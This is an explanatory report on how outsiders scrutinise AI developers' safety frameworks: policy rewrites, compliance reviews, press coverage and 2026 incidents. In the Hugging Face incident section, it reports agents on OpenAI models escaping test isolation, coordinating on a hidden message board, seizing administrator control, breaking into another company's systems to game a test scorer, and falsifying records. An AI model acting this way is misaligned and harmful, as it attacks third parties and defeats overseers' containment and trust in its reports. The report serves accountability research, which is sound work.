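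| Google DeepMind, 2.0 and 3.0 | Threshold for speeding up AI research | Compared with 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x" | Compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 and 3.0 | Who oversees decisions | Names three councils | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 and 3.0 | Competitors | No provision | May weigh added risk relative to competitors when deciding on a release |

Most of these edits are only a few words long, but they make a breach much harder to prove. A critic could have proved a breach of xAI's earlier policy by showing that the company failed to notify the police immediately. Now that the policy says only that xAI "may" notify them, failing to do so would not be a breach.

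Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either company's changes. They acknowledge that a company might simplify its public text while improving its internal practice. xAI could also say that its February document was only a draft, though the August version was still weaker in these respects. The August version did contain the numerical limit on lying that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded.

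The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind's revision with extending the framework to manipulation, misalignment and internal use. But it also lists Google DeepMind, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, among the companies that have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors do.

### OpenAI's competitor clause and unfinished rewrite

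Under the competitor clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework, a rival's dangerous release can justify weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that provisions like this make each company's standards depend on its rivals'. Suppose Larkfield and two rivals each promise only to be a little safer than the least careful of the others. If one rival removes a filter, the other two companies can relax their own safeguards without any company breaking its promise. The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, points out that a company with fixed thresholds could fall behind less careful competitors.

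The conditions on OpenAI's clause should slow such a slide. OpenAI would have to tell the public if it used the clause, and it doesn't appear to have announced any use. xAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, revised their policies without telling readers about the changes.

OpenAI began its next revision while one of its models was close to its highest threshold. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, it announced a rewrite of the framework, explaining that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

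OpenAI applied its existing threshold instead of raising it to let its model through. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical two weeks later, it linked to the 2025 version of the framework. The new version was probably not ready, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published it since.

OpenAI's actions around the rewrite suggest it was tightening its rules. It held back its largest planned training run of one kind and suspended work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security standards. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said of the time needed to meet the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports a 20% overhead for the new monitoring, which seems to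 mean that it uses computing power equal to about 20% of the work it covers. Until OpenAI publishes the text, though, nobody can check whether it has also loosened any rules.

### Karnofsky's case for revision

Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 with METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Writing in a personal capacity, he says he spent about a year pushing for the changes in version 3.0. He thinks rigid thresholds can make a company less honest about its models.

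Karnofsky starts with a success of Anthropic's old policy, which required strong defences against jailbreaks. This was hard but achievable, and departments with other priorities cooperated because everyone knew the company had publicly committed to it. He believes the defences would otherwise have been weaker.

But people understood the next levels to require protecting models from theft by states, and Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years. Staff could therefore badly damage the company by judging that a model had crossed the threshold. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", but says he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements.

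In the deterrence models, a heavier penalty makes a breach less attractive. Here, a developer incurs the penalty by admitting that a model is dangerous. Suppose Larkfield must pause for a year if its staff decide that a model has crossed a threshold, and the tests leave them evenly divided. Doubling the pause to two years gives them more reason to decide that it has not, even though the evidence is the same.

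Karnofsky also argues that a pause would achieve little, because models can fall in what he calls a "grey zone", where a developer can show neither that they are safe nor that they are dangerous. Anthropic switched on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that if Anthropic paused on such evidence, competitors would carry on and the public would think the company was raising a false alarm.

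Finally, he thought waiting would make the change look worse. If Anthropic had revised the pledge only when it had to pause, other companies would have learned that such promises last only until they become hard to keep. He wanted a "principled revision" before then, and thought the last chance to make one "could be relatively soon".

Williams and Freund were initially critical but came to a similar view. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, invoked its escape clause, or dropped the pledge openly. Invoking the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to understate the added risk. They prefer dropping the pledge openly, but worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

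### The critics' case

Critics argue that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that drops the promise because of competition removes it just when it is needed. According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave TIME a reason close to the one they had expected, saying the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

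One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected, in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic had not committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". He also said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it, but says he always saw the policy as a first version.

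Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. If the claims are true, the pledge brought Anthropic staff and goodwill that it keeps after dropping the pledge. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay, also raises the question of whether Anthropic gained from people's reactions to promises it later withdrew.

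A third commenter complained that few people had mentioned the money at stake. Karnofsky stands to become very rich through his marriage if Anthropic goes public. That is a reason to be cautious about his judgement that a pause would be pointless, but less of a reason to doubt that he felt pressure to call models safe, since admitting this doesn't flatter the company.

Another possible remedy for the pressure he describes is to have an independent body decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Larkfield's staff would then have no reason to slant their answer. Anthropic has moved slightly in this direction by having outside reviewers comment on its Risk Reports, but they don't decide whether it can proceed. An outside judge wouldn't solve the problem of competitors who carry on, so the argument for dropping the pledge depends more on competition than on honesty.

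### Checking the arguments against the record

Several of the changes came close to a release or another important step:

| Change | What followed | Reasons published? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to define level 4 tests, March 2025 | Claude Opus 4, less than two months later | Yes, but missing from the web summary |
| Anthropic narrows level 3 security, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, about a week later | Yes |
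| xAI weakens several commitments, August 2025 | Grok Code Fast 1, a week later | No |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Internal use of Claude Mythos Preview, the same day | Yes, at length |
| OpenAI announces a rewrite, August 2026 | Astra rated Critical, two weeks later | Yes, but no new text yet |

The timing of a policy change proves little by itself, because developers release models so often. If a company makes five evenly spaced releases a year, a policy change on a random date has about a 10% chance of falling in the week before a release and an 82% chance of falling in the 60 days before one. A gap of two months is therefore unremarkable. A gap of a week is more suspicious, but critics notice those cases and rarely count the revisions made when no release was near.

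A more informative question is whether the old clause would have affected the next model. For both of Anthropic's 2025 changes, it would have. Without the first change, Anthropic would have had to publish a set of tests when it released Claude Opus 4, and without the second, it would have had to protect that model from more of its own employees. The connection is looser for version 3.0. Anthropic had not said that any model required a pause, and Karnofsky says work on the revision had been going on for much longer. But he and his critics agree that the pledge was likely to become burdensome soon.

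Some evidence supports his account of the pressure. Before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that its judgement on Claude Opus 4.6 was more subjective than it would like, and such pressure could do most harm when judgement is subjective. His account explains much less about the changes at other companies. Google DeepMind deleted the names of three councils and xAI replaced "would" with "may", but neither change made staff more honest about a model's abilities. Neither company said what, if anything, it had learned that justified the change.

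Published reasons help outsiders judge a policy change, but they don't settle whether the company is learning from experience or backing away from a commitment. In 2024, Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it changed the interval to six months. It said the short interval had led to rushed tests. That is plausible, but the change also made the rule easier to keep. Outsiders could judge the explanation better if they could see whether the tests improved afterwards.

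They can apply a similar check to the safety goals that Anthropic introduced to replace some of its old commitments. Anthropic calls these goals "ambitious, yet achievable". By 2 April 2026, less than six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, it had met two of them by launching research projects on security and writing an internal report on data retention. It replaced the security research goal with more detailed ones. Starting a project is a modest achievement, so the later goals will be a better test of whether the new approach gets difficult work done.

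### How outsiders find the changes

The basic method is to save each version of a policy and compare it with the next. Software can mark every changed word in seconds. Someone then has to decide which changes matter, usually by looking for numbers, deadlines and names that were removed, and for verbs like "will" that were changed to "may". The Midas Project does this continuously and publishes changes and alleged violations on a tracker called Watchtower. If a developer replaces a page without keeping the old one, critics can look for a dated copy in a public web archive.

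Anthropic makes policy changes easier to trace than most developers do. It keeps old versions online, maintains a changelog and publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its recent updates. There is no comparison for version 3.0, but one would not have helped much because so little of the old text survived. When a policy is completely rewritten, readers have to search for the replacement for each old promise, as Williams and Freund did.

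Frequent revisions make commitments harder to track, even for specialists. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, and then five between February and July 2026. In August 2026, Help Net Security listed harmful persuasion among the risks covered by OpenAI's framework, although OpenAI had stopped tracking it there in 2025. Stelling and colleagues noticed the less visible loss of a commitment in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which had set up a dedicated effort to identify new kinds of risk. None of the twelve frameworks they scored now makes a comparable commitment.

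Comparing texts also can't reveal a change of interpretation, such as OpenAI's reading of an unchanged clause when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Rules for changing the rules

Stelling and colleagues recommend the mildest remedy, a changelog that gives a reason for each change. Anthropic already promises to record its changes, and its board must approve them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Anthropic promises to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, so critics can't object in time. California's law doesn't solve this problem, because it lets developers explain a change up to 30 days after making it.

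If Anthropic had needed to give 60 days' notice before changing its policy, its promise to define the level 4 tests would still have been in force when it released Claude Opus 4. It would have had to publish the tests, delay the model or openly break the promise. A notice period would also slow down improvements, so a sensible rule would let developers tighten their policies immediately and make them wait only to loosen them. Someone would have to decide whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, and that would be hard for a revision like version 3.0, which did both.

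A stricter rule would forbid policy changes while a release is pending. Large developers almost always have another model on the way, so under a literal ban they could almost never change their policies. They could instead judge each model by the policy in force when its training began, and apply any weaker rules only to later models. OpenAI did something close to this when it assessed Astra under its existing framework while rewriting that framework. Such a rule would rely on developers to say when training began, and outsiders usually can't check that date.

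## Incidents and inside reviews: what public documents did not show

An outsider with only a policy and a system card usually can't tell whether a filter was running, or how well the developer contained a model during testing. These facts mostly come out when something goes wrong in public or when the developer gives someone access to its records. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that one of its main safeguards had been off for eleven months on the platforms its contractors used.

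### What OpenAI intended its test controls to do

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a copy of a model that works on a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products. It therefore relied on containment and monitoring to control the agents.

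In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says it had intended each test run to have its own isolated environment, with internet access blocked or limited to controlled services, and had wanted to be able to trace what each model did on the network. OpenAI published this description after the incident, so it does not show what the company had promised beforehand. The promise in force was the more general one in the Preparedness Framework, which requires security controls of a set standard around any model rated High. OpenAI gave that rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models.

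Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and some used flaws in that service to reach the internet. The monitoring worked better than the isolation. It raised alerts before the attack, but staff did not recognise how serious the problem was.

### Two months of warnings

According to OpenAI, the trouble began on 8 May during ordinary training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution, and tried and failed to get onto the internet. Within a week, other agents were leaving notes for one another on the shared service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time.

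On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, and OpenAI tightened the rules for its use. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board.

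OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance in early July. It concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Some OpenAI staff had seen the problem more than six weeks before the attack, but no one stopped the tests for long in response.

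Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, concerned activity inside its own systems. OpenAI connected that activity to the break-in a day later, after its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had found matching traces. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, OpenAI might have taken longer to learn how far its agents had gone.

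The public learned these facts in a different order from the one in which they happened:

| Fact | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI found evidence on 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Agents had been getting around controls since May | 8 May to early July | August, partly at a security conference and then in OpenAI's report |
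| About 700 agents took part in the attack | 11–13 July | 26 August, from METR |

OpenAI also amended its description of the incident, adding that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that its upcoming model Astra was not involved. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that such corrections aren't evidence of a failure in public reporting, as long as the company dates them and doesn't change its claims silently. That seems right for an investigation still in progress, but anyone who judged OpenAI's conduct in July had incomplete information.

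### What METR's investigation added

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

METR also concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Errors in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. Fortune (2026) had instead reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data.

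This difference matters for safety frameworks because developers use test scores to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can deal with stolen answers by hiding the answers better, but agents that try to deceive the scorer could make the scores unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. These were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out that agents had altered other records without being detected.

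The investigation depended heavily on what OpenAI supplied. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and eventually gave them a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR says the return visits greatly improved its understanding and led to significant changes in the report.

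METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked to add. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR says that, apart from any removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits.

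The seven questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended or whether the planned fixes would work. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it, so the account of the missed warnings is OpenAI's own. OpenAI says that CrowdStrike, a security firm, validated key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers. The account is unflattering, which makes it more believable, though a company can admit some mistakes and leave out others.

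### Had the models reached Critical?

The incident also led critics to question whether OpenAI had applied the right capability threshold. They thought the models had either exploited unknown flaws "of all severity levels" or carried out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. Either would put the models at Critical, the threshold at which OpenAI must halt development.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it had met the Critical criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the incident didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how that threshold worked. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project suggested that the phrase on severity might require a flaw that lets an attacker control the core of a computer's operating system.

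OpenAI's August report contains evidence the experts didn't have. OpenAI wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the framework's description of a well-defended target. It also called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, which supports the view that the attack was new.

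The report gives the critics less support on severity. It describes agents exploiting a flaw in the core of an operating system on 19 July, but that flaw was already public, so it wouldn't count as unknown. The agents did exploit unknown flaws in other software, but whether those were severe enough depends on a phrase the framework does not define.

Another difficulty is that OpenAI rates models, while the attack involved hundreds of copies of two models. OpenAI attributes the main sequence of steps to the unreleased research model, but agents shared stolen credentials and techniques. A developer that tests one copy at a time could rate a model High even though many copies working together can do what the Critical threshold describes. The framework would be more useful if it stated whether the threshold applies to one copy or to a group.

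OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about the rating, but said its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing a review. On 25 July, the day Fortune published the experts' views, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. That was much of what a Critical rating would have required. But the framework also sets conditions OpenAI must meet before resuming development, whereas a company that pauses voluntarily can set its own. The rating could also have affected GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the attack and was already available to customers.

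In September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, which shows that the company is willing to use the rating. This doesn't settle the dispute over the July models because Astra is a different model, although a model from the same family took part in the separate attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI first applied the rating about six weeks after learning what the research model had done, which would be a delay if that model also met the threshold.

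### Anthropic's missing filters

Anthropic's failure had no known victim, and the public learned of it because Anthropic disclosed it. Since May 2025, Anthropic had used filters to stop certain models from helping people build biological weapons. In its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, Anthropic said that, until April 2026, these filters had not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports, citing the Risk Report, that about 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges.

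A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the system that logs suspicious conversations, so staff checking the logs would have found nothing wrong. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic said many contractors had not been screened well enough to stop even the less capable attackers it worries about.

The filters belonged to the level 3 safeguards that Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4. While planning those safeguards in October 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might relax them for some partners, but only after enhanced checks on whether a partner was trustworthy and its work beneficial. The contractor platforms didn't match that plan, but Anthropic had described it as non-binding, so the mismatch alone doesn't prove that Anthropic broke its policy. A critic would have to show that the policy's binding requirements covered contractors as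 well as customers. If they did, a safeguard was missing, as with Larkfield's filter, but for eleven months instead of three weeks.

The Next Web doesn't say how Anthropic discovered the gap. In April 2026, an outside tip revealed a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, which was exposed without the biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained that problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

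After discovering the filter gap, Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written on the platforms during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

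The search is reassuring but has two weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledged that someone planning an attack could probably have been hired by a vendor to test the models' defences. That person's conversations would most likely be among the 378, of which staff read only 8%. The search also depended on Claude Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous conversations.

Anthropic rated this risk as very low in its first Risk Report, published in February while the filters were still off. It now says the rating should have been low, because the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent commentary, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". Even careful readers of the February report could not have corrected the rating, because only Anthropic could have known that the filters were off. Anthropic also said the discovery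 suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests are another reason to take that warning seriously. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old test runs and found three incidents in which its models had also broken into real organisations' systems. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic claimed it would probably notice serious misbehaviour, yet it had missed these incidents until another company's failure prompted it to look. US Representative Casar's office asked Anthropic in a letter what the runs covered and whether it could now affirm that there were no other incidents.

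### A Claude model checks the draft

Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave a Claude model, Mythos 5, access to its internal messages, documents and code. The model then spent 24 minutes checking whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted what the company knew.

According to The Next Web, the model's review opened by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the draft candid and largely faithful to the record, but found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also said that a system for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was especially informative about whether its models follow their intended values. The review said Anthropic could have published a less detailed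 version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them, but did not revise the report to address them fully. It said that, given more time, some of them would have been worth covering in more detail. Readers therefore know that the redacted incident exists but not what happened.

The model may be reluctant to criticise itself or its maker, but the conflict of interest is wider than that, because Anthropic also trained the model, wrote its instructions, chose what it could see and decided whether to publish its answer. Publishing criticism is some evidence that Anthropic didn't simply want praise, but an outsider can't tell what the model overlooked.

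METR had a similar problem at OpenAI. There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR found that the model made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR's researchers spot-checked the model's work, which makes the conclusions more reliable than an AI review alone, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

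### What a compliance review would examine

A compliance review uses internal records to check whether a developer followed its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outside reviewers do this. A company could pass such a review with a weak framework. The paper uses a separate term, adequacy review, for judging whether the framework and its safeguards are good enough.

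The paper describes three versions of such a review:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI testing firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Published documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also day-to-day operations, code and monitoring systems |
| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn it into a short list of checks | Turn it into a detailed list of checks |
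| Publication | Only the fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected parties | A public summary, with details for selected parties |
| If the company fails | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | As needed | Every year | Every year |

The choice of evidence would have determined whether a reviewer found the gap in Anthropic's filters. A minimalist reviewer would have read that certain models must have filters and confirmed that a team was responsible for them. A comprehensive reviewer could have listed every route to those models, sent a test request through each, and checked whether the filter blocked and logged it. On the contractor platforms, the request would have gone through and left no record. This check would have been simple if the reviewer knew the platforms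 existed.

The same approach would have helped less with OpenAI's test environment, because the agents exploited flaws that nobody had discovered. But a reviewer with access to incident records in early July could have found the 27 June alert and asked why the test had continued.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance even before the reviewer arrives, citing research that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit. They also cite evidence that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they haven't reported to senior managers. That could have mattered at OpenAI, where an internal team had seen the message board. But staff may censor themselves if they know a reviewer will read what they write, so a review could leave managers less informed.

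Reviewers can create security risks. Homewood and colleagues describe a case in which an insider from Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive data belonging to the bank Capital One. Another study counted 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Homewood and colleagues recommend vetting reviewers, restricting what each of them can see and recording which files they open. They argue that reviews may still improve security overall by finding weaknesses, as reviews do in banking and cloud computing.

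### Reviews that companies have tried

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning third-party compliance reviews. Several other kinds of inside review have since taken place, and Anthropic had already reviewed itself in 2024:

| Review | What it assessed | What the reviewer could see | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's review of itself, 2024 | Whether it had followed its first policy | Its own records | Anthropic |
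| Internal team and METR, Anthropic's 2025 pilot | Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage | The full report, including redacted passages | Anthropic, after asking both for their views on the redactions |
| METR on Anthropic's February 2026 report | One section, on AI that automates research | The section and some non-public material | METR published two versions of its review |
| METR at OpenAI, August 2026 | Seven questions about the agents' behaviour | About 1,300 transcripts, messages and interviews with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
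| Claude model, August 2026 | Whether Anthropic's draft was misleading | Internal messages, documents and code | Anthropic |

Only Anthropic's 2024 review checked compliance with a safety framework, and Anthropic carried it out itself. Besides the late tests mentioned earlier, the review found three shortfalls. Anthropic had replaced the planned tests of its models' autonomy without updating the policy, omitted some basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, and failed to design one set of tests to give as much advance warning as the policy required. Anthropic judged the risk from each to be minimal. The review found problems that checks of public documents would probably miss, since outsiders would have struggled to discover the omitted techniques or judge the warning margin from published results. But Anthropic also decided how serious the shortfalls were, and it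 dealt with several partly by changing the policy.

METR's reviews for Anthropic were more independent but addressed a different question. Anthropic says that in the 2025 pilot it gave METR the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In reviewing the February 2026 report, METR examined the claim that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

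That verdict comes from the updated review, which took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) published it alongside the original review, which assessed the report as METR first received it. METR recommended that readers use the original, which shows what METR thought before Anthropic responded. The review covered only the section on automated research, so it was unlikely to find the missing biological filters, even though Anthropic's report as a whole had overlooked the contractor platforms.

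Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve any outside reviewers, did not use its new power to request a review of the August report. He thinks it should at least do so next time. Anthropic admitted in that report that its previous report was wrong and that similar problems might remain, which strengthens his case.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company over time, could provide more continuous scrutiny than a single visit. OpenAI announced a programme of this kind after its chief executive's promise of September 2026. The announcement and researchers' criticism of it concern the terms of access and don't show whether the evaluators have started work. Even embedded evaluators would have missed the message board if they could not read the channels where staff discussed it.

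### Reviewers who need an invitation

METR had proposed a much broader investigation than the one it carried out at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and suggested that narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. From its narrower inquiry at OpenAI, METR learned a great deal about the agents but much less about the company.

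METR was also unusually open about its incentives. It relies on good relationships with developers, and wrote that it was conscious during the investigation that its conduct might discourage companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents. This affected its judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Some tact is reasonable, since reviewers without a legal right of access need companies to let them in. But readers can't tell how much of a report's restraint comes from the evidence and how much from the reviewer wanting to be invited back. Reviewers with a legal right of access, as in some of the statutory audits that lawmakers have considered, would have less reason for this concern.

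## Press coverage and limited attention

Reporters don't need a developer's permission to investigate it, and they reach people who would never read a system card. They can also question the company and publish its answer, or report that it didn't answer. Press coverage sometimes works quickly. In 2024, OpenAI dropped a contract term within a week of the first news story about it, after using the term for about five years. But in 2025, Google took nearly five months to tell reporters whether it had given its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the British government for testing.

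### OpenAI's exit agreements

On Friday 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Even mentioning the agreement would break it, according to an extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Equity often makes up most of what OpenAI's staff expect to earn.

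Former employees who had signed OpenAI's agreement could not criticise the company in public without breaking its terms. The terms weren't part of a safety framework, but they affected whether anyone could enforce one, because staff are often the only people who know that a developer skipped a test or switched off a safeguard.

OpenAI first told Vox that it would not take equity from people who declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." The next day, Altman acknowledged that the exit documents had threatened to cancel equity. He said that OpenAI had never cancelled any and was already changing the wording, and that he "did not know this was happening and i should have".

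On 22 May, Vox published leaked documents that made the executives' account harder to believe. One letter required departing staff to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had signed the letter, but he had told staff that the term dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it only about a month earlier, according to an extract that Hasnain quotes. Altman had also signed some of the company's documents, and Gizmodo wrote that the leak suggested he had known. His signature doesn't prove that, because he may not have read them closely. Kwon's account is harder to defend because the letter he signed stated the condition plainly.

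The following day, OpenAI promised current and former staff in a memo that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed. "We're incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now," a spokesperson told CNBC. Quartz reported that OpenAI also removed the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the ban bound both sides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that "a majority" had been released. Outsiders couldn't easily check how many people remained bound, because those people could not say so.

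Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite this episode as an example of the press changing how a company works. The dates support this, since by Kwon's account OpenAI had known about the term for a month but told former staff they were free of it only after two damaging stories. Altman's claim that a change was already under way may still be true, in which case Vox sped it up rather than caused it. OpenAI was also dealing with other bad news. Fortune (2024) listed the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint about a ChatGPT voice that sounded like hers, as well as reports that OpenAI had not given its Superalignment safety team the computing power it had promised.

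This was an easy case for the press. The story affected OpenAI's own employees, who could leave and who now had reason to worry about their equity. The leaked documents left little room for dispute about what they meant. OpenAI could also correct the problem easily, by changing a contract without delaying a model.

The correction also left other restrictions in place. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees publicly warned that AI companies were being reckless. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint in the press coverage, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggested that the group said so little because other agreements still required its members to keep OpenAI's information confidential.

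### Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The company published no model card (Google's term for a system card). Anyone could see that the card was missing, so reporters had nothing to uncover and could only keep asking Google why.

Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told the technology site TechCrunch that the model had no card because the release was "experimental". She said such releases were limited and let Google collect feedback before a full launch. But as TIME later pointed out, Google had by then given the model to all its free users and announced that it wanted to get it "into more people's hands asap".

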